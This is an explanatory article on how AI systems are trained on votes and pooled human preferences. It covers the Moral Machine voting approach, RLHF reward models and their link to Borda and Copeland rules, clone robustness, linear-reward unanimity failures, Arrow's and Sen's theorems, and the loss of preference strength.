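# Training AI systems on votes and other aggregated human preferences, and how it fails

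## How AI systems are trained on votes and pooled preferences

To train an AI system on aggregated human preferences, developers ask many people to judge what the system does or might do, combine the answers, and train the system towards the combined result. The judgments can be votes on moral dilemmas, choices between two chatbot answers, or thumbs-up ratings. A person who gives them for this purpose is called an annotator. These methods are useful because nobody can write out in full what a good answer is, but people are far better at recognising one, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field.

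People disagree, but training needs a single target. An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns many people's preferences into one choice, ranking or score. Elections use such rules, and social choice theory is the mathematical study of them. AI developers aggregate preferences either explicitly or implicitly. In the explicit approach, researchers build a model of each voter and then apply a voting rule to the models' predictions. In the implicit approach, which is the usual one for chatbots, engineers fit one scoring function to everyone's comparisons at once. They don't have to choose a voting rule, but the fitting process still determines how disagreements are resolved.

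### One set of ballots, two winners

Suppose a chatbot could answer a question in three ways, A, B and C, and 100 people rank the three. Fifty-one of them rank A first, B second and C third. The other 49 rank B first, C second and A third. The full list of rankings is called the preference profile.

Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, sets out the standard rules. Plurality counts only first places, so A wins by 51 to 49. The Borda rule uses the whole ranking. Each ballot gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, so with three options, first place earns two points, second earns one and last earns none. A gets 2 × 51 = 102 points. B gets 51 points from the people who put it second and 98 from those who put it first, for a total of 149. C gets 49, so B wins under Borda.

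Other rules compare options two at a time. Fifty-one people, a majority, prefer A to both B and C, so A is the Condorcet winner, the option that a majority prefers to each of the others. The Copeland rule gives each option a point for every comparison it wins and picks the option with the most points.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first places) | 51 | 49 | 0 | A |
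| Copeland (pairwise contests won) | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Borda (points) | 102 | 149 | 49 | B |

The rules pick different winners because 49 people put A last. Plurality and pairwise majority are unaffected by how low the losing voters rank the winner, but Borda scores depend on it, and nobody ranks B lower than second. Borda scores also rank the options by their average win rate against the others, which matters for AI training. B wins 49% of the time against A and 100% against C, an average of 74.5%. A wins 51% of the time against each rival, so its average is 51%. Borda's result therefore depends on which rivals are on the ballot. Without C, which nobody ranks first, A wins the Borda count by 51 points to 49.

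A Condorcet winner need not exist. Suppose one voter ranks A over B over C, a second ranks B over C over A, and a third ranks C over A over B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Majority preferences can form such a loop, called a Condorcet cycle, even when each voter's ranking is consistent.

### The explicit route: a vote among models of the voters

The clearest case of deliberate voting is *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017; presented at a conference in 2018). It considers a driverless car whose brakes have failed and which can only choose whom to hit. Because ethicists disagree on the right principles for such a case, the paper proposes using society's judgment as a substitute, but only when no technical solution or legal rule settles the matter. The system works in four steps.

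The researchers took their comparisons from Moral Machine, a public website that showed visitors 13 dilemmas per session. In each dilemma, the visitor chose between two outcomes, each of which sacrificed one group to spare another. The dataset holds 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 voters, about 14 per voter. Each outcome is represented by 22 numerical features: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are of each of 20 character types, such as a pregnant woman or a dog. The researchers added the total number of characters as a twenty-third feature.

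In the learning step the system fits a model to each voter separately. The model gives the voter one weight per feature and values an outcome at the weighted sum of its features plus some random noise with a bell-shaped distribution (statisticians know this as the Thurstone-Mosteller model). If w is the voter's list of weights, the chance that the voter picks outcome X over outcome Z is

Φ(w · (X − Z)),

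where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal values give a chance of 50%, and an advantage of one unit gives about 84%. The fit selects the weights under which the voter's actual answers were most probable. From then on the model can predict the voter's choice in dilemmas that the voter never saw.

Those predictions become more accurate as each voter gives more answers. In simulations with ten features and five options per dilemma, the winner computed from the learned weights matched the winner under the true weights 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4% after 100. For Moral Machine, Noothigattu and colleagues had to estimate 23 weights per visitor from about 14 answers, which they concede may be too few for accurate models of individuals. They point to later work that predicts the Moral Machine choices better by estimating the voters' weights jointly, so that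 each voter's model uses information from the others.

Next comes summarisation. A car in an emergency has a fraction of a second and cannot consult 1.3 million models, so the researchers compress them into one beforehand. Ideally the compressed model would reproduce the full spread of rankings in the population. They found no straightforward way to compute such a model and instead matched the average value that voters place on each outcome, which comes down to taking the arithmetic mean of all the weight lists. A voter with a weight of +1 on some feature and a voter with −1 cancel out. (Whether averaging is fair to voters is a separate question, which arises again with strategic voting.)

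The last step, aggregation, happens while the car is driving. The summary model implies a probability for every possible ranking of the outcomes now open to the car. The system treats these probabilities as a preference profile and applies a voting rule. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of rule does not matter here, although it did with the 100 voters above, provided the rule treats all voters alike and all options alike, and an option never loses by moving up on someone's ballot. Any such rule picks the outcome with the highest average value as a winner, possibly in a tie. Plurality, Borda and Copeland all qualify, so the car can skip the vote and find the best outcome by comparing a few sums.

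The summary model gives every outcome a score and applies the same noise to all of them. Any ranking that places a higher-scoring outcome above a lower-scoring one is therefore at least as probable as the same ranking with those two swapped. The proof relies on this property, because it means no reasonable rule can prefer the lower-scoring outcome. The profile of 51 and 49 lacks the property, so no summary model of this type could reproduce it. Fifty-one people rank A over B over C and nobody holds that ranking with A and B swapped, which favors A. The other 49 rank B over C over A and nobody holds that ranking with A and B swapped, which favors B. The voting rules agree in the fourth step because the averaging in the third step has already removed the disagreements that would make their results differ.

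The researchers also measured how often averaging the voter models changed the outcome. On 3,000 test dilemmas, they compared the averaged model's choice with the Borda winner computed from a sample of the individual voter models. The two matched in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. These rates are high, but they only measure agreement between models. Nobody knows what the 1.3 million voters would have chosen in the test dilemmas, so the researchers accept that they could not check the learning step on the real data. They also question the ballot itself, because Moral Machine includes gender and profession, which arguably should not decide who lives, and leaves out the probability and degree of harm.

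The approach works better with better-informed voters. Noothigattu and colleagues describe its use with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends donated food to other organisations. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

### The implicit route: reinforcement learning from human feedback

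Chatbot developers usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rather than a vote in this sense. RLHF trains a model to score highly on a reward learned from human comparisons. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version, in which people watched two short clips of a system's behaviour and marked the better one. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to general instruction-following at OpenAI, producing the InstructGPT family of models.

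The procedure starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good responses, and the team trained the model to imitate these examples. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, and each pair shows which of two responses the contractor ranked higher.

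From these pairs the team trained a reward model, a function that gives each answer one number and is meant to predict which answers people prefer. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, then

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so as to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the loss

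L(r) = − Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where the sum runs over all recorded pairs, y⁺ is the answer that the annotator chose and y⁻ the one that the annotator rejected. The loss falls when the chosen answer's lead grows. When two annotators choose opposite sides of the same pair, their terms pull the lead in opposite directions and it comes to rest in between. Under ideal conditions the resulting scores put the answers in the same order as the Borda rule.

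The final stage changes the chatbot. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left unchecked, this would push the chatbot towards strange text for which the reward model's scores mean little, so the objective includes a penalty for leaving the starting model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the chatbot under training and π₀ the starting model. E stands for the average over prompts and the chatbot's own answers, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' answer probabilities have drifted apart. The number β is the tilt strength: the larger it is, the weaker the penalty and the harder the push towards high reward. (Many papers, that of Ouyang and colleagues among them, write β where this formula has 1/β.) For a single prompt the best possible solution has a simple form,

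π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)),

so the chatbot keeps its starting probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

A small example shows the effect of the exponential. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, which the starting model gives equally often, and 51 of 100 annotators prefer A. The Bradley-Terry fit scores A higher than B by log(51/49), or about 0.04. With a tilt strength of 1, the trained model answers A 51% of the time, matching the share of annotators who prefer it. With the same comparisons, it answers A 60% of the time at a tilt strength of 10 and 98% at 100.

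*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) rearranges this solution to express the reward through the chatbot's own probabilities. The method it introduced, direct preference optimisation (DPO), lets developers train the chatbot on the comparisons in one step, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

The method worked very well by Ouyang and colleagues' own measure, the preferences of the contractors they hired as labellers. The labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the untuned GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. However, any two labellers agreed on only about 73% of comparisons. In a section headed "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the labellers were mostly English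 speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, that the researchers wrote the labelling instructions, and that OpenAI's early customers supplied most of the prompts.

More developers now use this pipeline, and they follow it less strictly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still presents these stages as standard, but adds that in production developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models, and that a language model can replace the human annotator. Some developers collect no new human judgments at all. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) takes its prompts from a public preference dataset, ignores the dataset's human labels in this stage, and uses an open reward model for every score. Preference training also no longer covers everything a model learns after its initial training on text. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers often skip it for agents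 and for reasoning tasks where a program can check the answer. It does little to make a model's answers correct, and works better for shaping its taste, where people also have the most reason to differ.

### What each route discards

A minority preference is one held by fewer than half of the people asked about a choice. In the profile of 100 voters, the preference for B over A is one.

On the explicit route, such preferences are preserved until the averaging step. Suppose 51 voters put a weight of +1 on some feature and 49 put −1. The mean is +0.02, and in a dilemma where nothing else differs, the car acts on +0.02 exactly as it would on +1. The 49 still have some influence, because a weight near zero is easily outweighed when another feature also differs. But the system no longer has any record that the voters were split into two groups.

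RLHF drops that information sooner. The standard reward model takes in a prompt and an answer but has no input for who is judging, so a dissenting group can appear only as a narrower gap between scores. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects remove even that gap by keeping only the majority's choice on each pair and treating the other judgments as noise. In the profile above, A's 51 to 49 win over B would then count the same as B's 100 to 0 win over C. Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor label most comparisons to save money, so the data could not show any disagreement on those pairs. They suggest that collecting several labels per comparison would help to locate disagreements, and that the judgments of a minority group's members should perhaps count for more on text about that group.

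A ballot does not record a voter's internal preference, which includes how strongly they want something, their reasons, any inner conflict, and whether their view is settled at all. Of the 49 voters who rank A last, one may find A intolerable and another may hardly care, but their ballots are identical. The weights and scores fitted to the votes do not recover this missing strength. A large weight in a voter's model means that the voter's answers follow that feature predictably, which can also happen when the preference is mild but steady. A score gap of 0.04 between two answers could come from 100 people with firm and opposite views, or from 100 people who each choose almost at random.

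The training data also fails to capture inner conflict. In the 2017 experiments with video clips, if a person marked two clips as equally good, the system counted half a vote for each. If they marked the clips as impossible to compare, the system left the pair out of its data. According to Stanford's chapter, a choice may also reflect habit, fatigue or the setting of the question rather than a settled view. In its example, a smart pantry offers someone crisps, the person eats them every time, and the pantry infers a preference that the person might well disown.

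Researchers have studied these losses with several kinds of evidence. Theorems show what a given rule must lose, or which voters have an incentive to misreport their preferences, under stated assumptions about the voters. Preference datasets in which several people judged the same answers show how often a majority label hides real disagreement, and consistency tests check whether people's recorded choices express what they want. Training experiments compare models that learn from pooled preferences with models that keep groups separate. Other evidence comes from experiments in which members of the public vote on how an AI system should behave, and from deployed systems that are steered or ranked by users' votes.

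## Theorems on which voting rule reward training applies

Under ideal conditions, Bradley-Terry scores rank options in the same order as the Borda count, and the proof takes a few lines. Most of the later results concern what happens when one of those conditions fails.

### Why Bradley-Terry scores follow the Borda count

We assume one prompt, a fixed list of answers, and a developer who knows exactly what share of people prefers each answer in every pair. We also assume that all pairs count equally and that the reward model can give each answer any number. P(y ≻ z) is the share of people who prefer y to z.

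Start with a single pair. If a share p prefers y, and y leads z by d = r(y) − r(z), the pair contributes

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

to the loss. As d grows, this quantity changes at the rate σ(d) − p, the predicted share minus the actual share. If the pair stood alone, the fit would stop where the two are equal, at d = log(p / (1 − p)). On a single pair, then, the method always gives the higher score to the majority's choice, as An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, point out.

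With three or more answers, each score takes part in several pairs. Moving r(y) changes the loss by the sum of these rates over all of y's rivals, and at the best fit that sum is zero. So for every answer y,

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y ≻ z), summing over all rivals z.

Dividing both sides by the number of rivals turns the left side into the average win rate that the model predicts for y, and the right side into y's actual average win rate, which is its Borda score. The fitted model must therefore match every answer's average win rate, but it can still mispredict individual pairs.

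We still need to show that a higher average means a higher reward. Adding y's comparison with itself, which counts as one half, to both sides makes the left side f(r(y)), where f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(z)) and the sum runs over all the answers, including y. The function f is the same for every answer and increases with t, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward, and vice versa.

In the profile of 100 voters (51 for A over B over C, 49 for B over C over A), the average win rates are 0.51 for A, 0.745 for B and 0.245 for C. With A's score fixed at 0, the equations give scores of about 0.71 for B and −0.80 for C.

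| Pair | Share who prefer the first answer | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 49% | 67% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |
| A over C | 51% | 69% |

The averages are correct, but the model predicts that two thirds of people prefer B to A, although a slight majority prefers A. If a chatbot starts by giving the three answers equally often, training it on these scores at a tilt strength of 10 makes it answer B 99.9% of the time.

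Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Several statisticians rediscovered it, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the result for RLHF.

Researchers disagree about whether the Borda order is a good one. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) give an example in which three people rank blue over red over green, and two rank red over green over blue. They find it counterintuitive that red wins the Borda count, by 7 points to 6, although three of the five people put blue first. But two people rank blue last, and nobody ranks red last. Halpern and colleagues say Borda rewards broad acceptability, and add the classic complaint that it favours bland options over distinctive ones. In the profile of 100, Borda happens to give the minority its first choice.

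### Majority labels change the rule to Copeland's

Many developers keep only the majority's choice on each pair, which replaces every share above one half with 1 and every share below it with 0. The proof above still applies, but to the altered shares, so an answer's average win rate is now the fraction of pairwise contests it wins. Ranking by that fraction is Copeland's rule. In the profile, the relabelling alone changes the winner from B to A.

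When A wins every recorded comparison, raising A's score always lowers the loss, so no finite score is best. The usual fix is to add a penalty on large scores, (λ/2) Σ r(y)². Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that with this penalty, each answer's actual average win rate equals its predicted average win rate plus λ times its score. That sum increases with the score, so ranking answers by score still gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate.

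An and colleagues propose a loss that implements Copeland's rule without relabelling. The loss flattens out once one answer is clearly ahead, so a large majority counts for little more than a narrow one. They prove that training with this loss ranks the majority's choice higher in any single pair. The ordinary loss does that too, so the proof does not establish a Copeland ranking across many answers. Their evidence for such a ranking comes largely from experiments with synthetic data.

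### Near-copies of an answer change the scores

With the full shares, A wins the Borda count when C is left off the list, and the fit puts A ahead of B by about 0.04. When C is included, B leads A by 0.71, though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. All 100 voters rank C immediately below B, as they might if C were a clumsier paraphrase of B. Voting theorists call such options clones. Adding C helps B because B wins every comparison between the two.

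Annotators who compare two near-identical texts would probably split evenly, so a single copy would do less damage. Enough copies can still reverse the order. Suppose B leads A and C, and we add reworded copies of A. People split evenly between any two versions of A and judge each copy against B and C exactly as they judge A. Each copy then adds a rival that A beats 50% of the time and B only 49%. After 47 copies A and B are tied, and the 48th puts A ahead. Lists this lopsided are plausible because language models tend to produce a few substantive answers in many wordings, as Halpern and colleagues note.

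Procaccia and colleagues turn this into a formal requirement. Let ρ(y, y′) measure how different two answers are. A training procedure is robust to approximate clones if for every tolerance δ > 0 there is a distance ε > 0 such that, whenever someone adds an answer y′ within ε of an existing answer y,

- the scores of y and y′ differ by at most δ, and
- no existing answer's score moves by more than δ.

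They prove that standard Bradley-Terry training fails the requirement, and they repair it with weights. Picture all possible answers as points in a region of space. Each answer on the list gets a weight w(y), the share of the region that lies closer to it than to any other listed answer. The new loss is

− Σ w(y) w(y′) P(y ≻ y′) log σ(r(y) − r(y′)) + (λ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)²,

where the first sum runs over ordered pairs of different answers. A and its 48 copies would now share roughly the weight that A had alone, so the copies would barely move the scores. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted procedure is robust, provided that distance is straight-line distance between the answers' feature vectors and that people's preferences change gradually with distance. They also tried it on answers to a single prompt, with language models as both writers and annotators. Adding clones moved the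 standard scores significantly more than the weighted ones.

The repair depends on a good measure of similarity. Halpern and colleagues observe that the developer no longer has to find duplicates but does have to specify when two answers count as close. This is difficult because inserting "not" can reverse a recommendation while leaving the text almost unchanged. If the measure treats the two versions as close, preferences change abruptly between them, whereas the proof requires preferences to change gradually between close answers. The weights also favour isolated answers, because an answer far from all the others represents a large part of the space. An eccentric answer can therefore count heavily whether or not anyone would want it.

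### A restricted reward model can overrule everyone

So far, each answer's score could be set independently of the others. Scores fitted this way respect unanimity, also called Pareto optimality, which requires that if everyone prefers y to z, y scores higher. This holds because y does at least as well as z against every other rival and wins their direct contest, so its average is higher. A real reward model has to score answers that no annotator has seen, so it computes scores from features of the text, using parameters that all answers share. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) showed in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that unanimity can then fail.

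The rewards studied here are linear. A pretrained language model turns each answer into a fixed list of features, training selects one weight per feature, and the reward is the weighted sum of the features. Each voter's preferences also follow a weighted sum, with weights the developer does not know.

An example adapted from Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, shows the mechanism with one voter. The answers a, b and c have the features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01), and the voter values an answer at half its first feature plus its second. The values are 0.5 for a, 0 for b and 0.005 for c, so the voter ranks a over c over b. Training fits a linear reward to the voter's comparisons, with two weights whose squares must add up to 1. The comparisons of a with b and of a with c both involve large differences in the first feature, so the loss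 falls most when nearly all the weight is on that feature. The comparison of c with b involves such small differences that it hardly affects the loss. The best weights are therefore close to (1, 0), which gives c a score of about −0.01 and ranks it below b, although the voter prefers c.

Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on the weights to a budget, which training uses on the comparisons that affect the loss most. No one has to impose a limit when voters disagree. If some people prefer y to z and others prefer z to y, the loss has one term that penalizes a large gap in favor of y and another that penalizes a large gap in favor of z, and together these terms keep the weights small.

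The construction by Ge and colleagues uses three answers, a, b and c, and a near-copy of each, a′, b′ and c′. A majority ranks them a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, and everyone else ranks them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. The large disagreements between the three groups of answers determine the weights, and the fitted reward puts c above c′ even though every voter prefers c′. The theorem covers a wide family of convex losses, including the commonly used Bradley-Terry and hinge losses. Rules in this family also fail pairwise majority consistency, meaning that the fitted reward may return a different ranking even when the majority's preferences form a complete ranking that some linear reward could reproduce. An and colleagues' claim that Bradley-Terry training respects unanimity is therefore correct for free scores but not for linear ones.

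Switching to majority labels does not help. Ge and colleagues prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that any linear rule that uses only the winner of each pairwise contest must sometimes violate unanimity. The proof uses a pattern of pairwise results in which one answer beats all the others, but every available linear ranking places some other answer above it. Whichever answer the rule places above the pairwise winner, some set of five voters produces the same pattern and unanimously prefers the pairwise winner to that answer. The rule gives the same ranking for all these sets of voters because the contests have the same winners.

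The failure comes from minimising a loss, and other ways of choosing a linear reward avoid it. Ge and colleagues design a version of Copeland's rule that considers only rankings consistent with every unanimous preference, and it satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) writes requirements like these as constraints in a linear program. Any solution to its stricter program respects unanimity and pairwise majorities and selects the Condorcet winner if one exists.

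Most developers will keep minimising losses, however, and a more flexible reward model may not be enough. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. But if the comparisons point equally in all directions of feature space and all have the same length, then under some further assumptions even a linear reward respects unanimity, including on pairs that no one compared. Pairwise majority consistency can still fail. No developer has data that uniform, but the result suggests choosing or reweighting comparisons so that a few common kinds don't dominate the fit.

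These are existence proofs, so they don't show how often a real reward model contradicts a unanimous preference. More complex models also require larger examples. For polynomials of degree 10, Hollender and Kraiczy's construction needs 112 carefully placed answers. Unanimity is also uncommon among large groups of annotators, as Halpern and colleagues accept. It is more likely when the "voters" are a handful of written principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the case that interests Hollender and Kraiczy. A violation in that case means an answer that is worse on every principle gets the higher reward.

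### Cycles and what a score cannot express

Even a reward model that can assign any score to any answer has to rank the answers from worst to best, and no ranking matches the majority preferences in a Condorcet cycle. Suppose two thirds of people prefer y₁ to y₂, two thirds prefer y₂ to y₃, and two thirds prefer y₃ to y₁. To match these shares, each answer's score would have to exceed the next one's by log 2, or about 0.69. The three differences would then add up to 2.08, but score differences around a loop always add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

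Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use this example to study the features on which a reward model relies. Two answers with identical features must get the same score. If the features do not separate y₁ from y₃, the model cannot register the preference between them, but it no longer faces a cycle either. Dong and colleagues prove that the loss in excess of a perfect predictor's is always the sum of two parts:

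excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost.

The embedding loss measures what is lost when the features merge different answers. The agreement cost measures how badly any single score fits the preferences that the features can still distinguish. Richer features reduce the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost by exposing more cycles. Dong and colleagues observed both trends as they added features, on synthetic data and on real ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of features, and they conclude that richer representations can make a reward model worse.

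The decomposition is sound, but the conclusion needs care. In the example with three answers, coarse and fine features both give all the answers equal scores, so the total loss is the same and only its division between the two parts of the sum changes. A model with finer features can always copy the scores of a model with coarser ones, so adding features cannot raise the lowest achievable total loss if fitting is exact and the gaps between scores are not capped. The minima at intermediate sizes probably come from imperfect fitting. The decomposition does show that better features cannot remove disagreement. Once the features distinguish all the answers, any excess loss that remains after the best fit comes from preferences that no score can express.

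How much this matters depends on how common cycles are and where they occur. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that if no answer is a Condorcet winner, the majority preferences must contain a cycle. A cycle can also occur when there is a Condorcet winner, since one answer can beat all the others while those below it form a cycle. Such a cycle spoils the scores of the lower answers but leaves a clear best answer. For cycles at the top, some researchers would let the chatbot choose at random among the tied answers, using a method called maximal lotteries.

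Dong and colleagues credit Liu and colleagues with a stronger result, that the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of annotators grows. Any such claim depends on a model of how people form their rankings. In the usual textbook model, each person independently picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. Under that model, adding annotators alone does not make a cycle nearly certain. With three answers, the chance of a cycle rises only from 5.6% for three annotators to about 8.8% for an unlimited number.

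If annotators rank answers at random, a long list of answers will almost certainly contain a cycle. With three annotators and 300 answers divided into 100 separate groups of three, each group independently has a 5.6% chance of forming a cycle, so the chance that none does is 0.944 to the power of 100, or about 0.3%. Real annotators agree about a great deal, which makes cycles rarer, so how often cycles occur in practice has to be measured from preference datasets.

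### Arrow, Sen and the case against universal alignment

The best-known theorem in social choice is a negative one. The economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking, and set four conditions:

- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers X to Y, so does the collective ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective order of X and Y depends only on how people rank X against Y.
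- **Transitivity:** the collective ranking contains no loops.
- **No dictator:** no single person's strict preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all four conditions. Reward training ranks options by numerical score, so it always satisfies transitivity and must violate at least one of the other three. With free scores, it violates independence. In the earlier profile of 100, for example, adding C reversed the order of A and B. A restricted reward model can also violate unanimity.

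Mishra (2023) argues in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* that even if annotators perfectly represented the users, no voting rule would be uniquely right for combining their judgments, and two companies with identical feedback could train different models. In one example, 30% of people rank X over Y over Z, 45% rank Y over Z over X, and 25% rank Z over X over Y. Plurality picks Y. If Z, which has the fewest first places, is eliminated and its supporters' votes pass to their next choice, X wins with 55%. (Mishra's text swaps the two winners.) These preferences also form a Condorcet cycle (55% prefer X to Y, 75% prefer Y to Z, and 70% prefer Z to X), so whichever option a rule picks, a majority prefers another.

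Mishra's second argument rests on a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen about private choices. Sen requires that at least two people each have the final say over some pair of options that concerns only them, and he proves that no rule can guarantee both this and unanimity for every possible set of preferences. The rankings printed in Mishra's adaptation, about labelling a political party fascist, do not produce the conflict, so Sen's original example is easier to follow. Prude and Lewd have one copy of a racy novel. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, next to read it himself, and least of all for it to go unread. Prude has the final say between reading it himself and nobody reading it, so Prude reading it is ruled out. Lewd has the final say between reading it himself and nobody reading it,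 so leaving it unread is ruled out. Both would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so unanimity rules out Lewd reading it, and no option is left.

For a chatbot, the private matter might be one user's wish never to see a certain stereotype. Mishra infers that RLHF cannot respect the private ethical preferences of all users at once, and that any system trained with it will be misaligned with every user in some respect. Mishra recommends that developers publish their voting rules and build systems for narrower groups of users.

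The recommendation to publish is good regardless of the theorems, because the choice between full shares and majority labels can by itself decide the winner. The claim about universal misalignment goes further than the proofs. Arrow and Sen show that each rule breaks a condition for at least one set of preferences, but they don't show how many sets do this. When everyone wants the same answer, every standard rule returns it. Sen's conflict also arises only when people care about each other's private choices and a single outcome binds them all, and a chatbot that adapts to each user need not impose a single outcome.

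### How far the classical theorems carry over

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, object that an election and a training run are different problems. An election has a fixed list of candidates, voters who in theory rank all of them, and a winner. In RLHF the possible answers are unlimited, each annotator sees only a few pairs, and the reward model has to score answers that do not yet exist for people who were not asked. Some classical conditions therefore have no clear counterpart in RLHF, such as the requirement that a majority's first choice win, because RLHF is not meant to pick a winner.

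Dai and Fleisig restate other conditions to cover unseen answers and voters. In their version of unanimity, if everyone in the population values answer a above a′ by more than a margin ε, the score of a must exceed that of a′ by more than ε. Their version of Condorcet consistency requires the same when the average difference in value across the population exceeds ε. They intend the average to capture majority preference, but it can favour the answer that the majority likes less. If 51 people value A above B by one unit and 49 value B above A by two, the average favours B by 0.47, although the majority prefers A. The restated condition therefore depends on how strongly people feel, which a pairwise choice does not record.

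The objection weakens the appeal to Arrow, whose theorem assumes that any combination of rankings can occur. Suppose answers differed only in length and each person wanted them either as long or as short as possible. Only two rankings could then occur, and with an odd number of voters, majority voting on each pair would satisfy all four of Arrow's conditions. Preferences about chatbot answers are more varied than that, but nobody has shown that they take every possible form.

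The objection is weaker against the results on Borda scores, clones and linear rewards, which were about reward training from the start. Ge and colleagues show that unanimity still fails when the learner has every voter's complete ranking, which is far more data than any developer has, so sparse data does not explain the failure.

Another reply concerns how developers collect labels. According to Dong and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues proved in 2025 that RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency and selects Condorcet winners if a single person labels each comparison. With free scores, this is because one label per pair makes every recorded share 0 or 1, so the fit ranks answers by their number of wins, as it does with majority labels. An answer that wins all its recorded comparisons therefore comes first, and if the records form a complete ranking, the win counts reproduce it.

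But the majority on each pair is then just one person's label. Suppose a different random voter from the 100 labels each of the three pairs in the profile. A, the true Condorcet winner, wins both of its comparisons only 26% of the time, while B wins both of its comparisons 49% of the time. In the remaining 25%, the three labels form a cycle, even though each of the 100 voters is consistent and their majority preferences contain no cycle.

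Single labels are common. Most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT, for example, had only one labeller each. Those comparisons covered tens of thousands of prompts, and a reward model with shared parameters partly averages over similar pairs. If the annotators of similar pairs split evenly, their labels together come close to the population's shares, and the model's scores probably move back towards the Borda order.

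## Theorems on lost minority preferences and lost strength of preference

Majority labels and full shares both record which answer people prefer, but not by how much. This matters when we ask how much the winning answer benefits people. Suppose we can write each person's benefit from each answer as a number. A developer who wants to serve the whole population would then look for the answer with the highest average benefit. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends this target by arguing that widely accepted axioms lead to adding up users' benefits. The target is modest, since a high average can still leave some people with no benefit.

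### Why comparisons cannot identify average benefit

Suppose 60% of people favour answer y over answer y′ by 0.25, and the other 40% favour y′ over y by 0.75. People sometimes choose the answer they like less, more often when their preference is weak. In this example, a person who favours y by d picks it with probability σ(η · d), where η = 8 sets how steeply the probability changes with d.

Someone who favours y by 0.25 picks it with probability σ(2), about 88%. Someone who favours y′ by 0.75 picks y with probability σ(−6), about 0.2%. The share of comparisons that y wins is therefore

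0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.002 ≈ 0.53.

On average, though, y is worse, because 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.75 = −0.15.

More comparisons would not reveal the mistake, because a developer who sees only the share cannot tell this population from a second one in which everyone favours y by 0.015. In the second population, y also wins 53% of comparisons, but it is the better answer.

This happens because the logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger. Tripling the strength of a preference from 0.25 to 0.75 raises the chance that a person picks the favoured answer only from 88% to 99.8%. Halpern and colleagues point out that the share of comparisons an answer wins would reveal the average difference only if choice probabilities rose linearly with strength. Noise in people's choices helps, because if everyone always picked the answer they preferred, y would win 60% of comparisons and the data would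 contain no information about strength.

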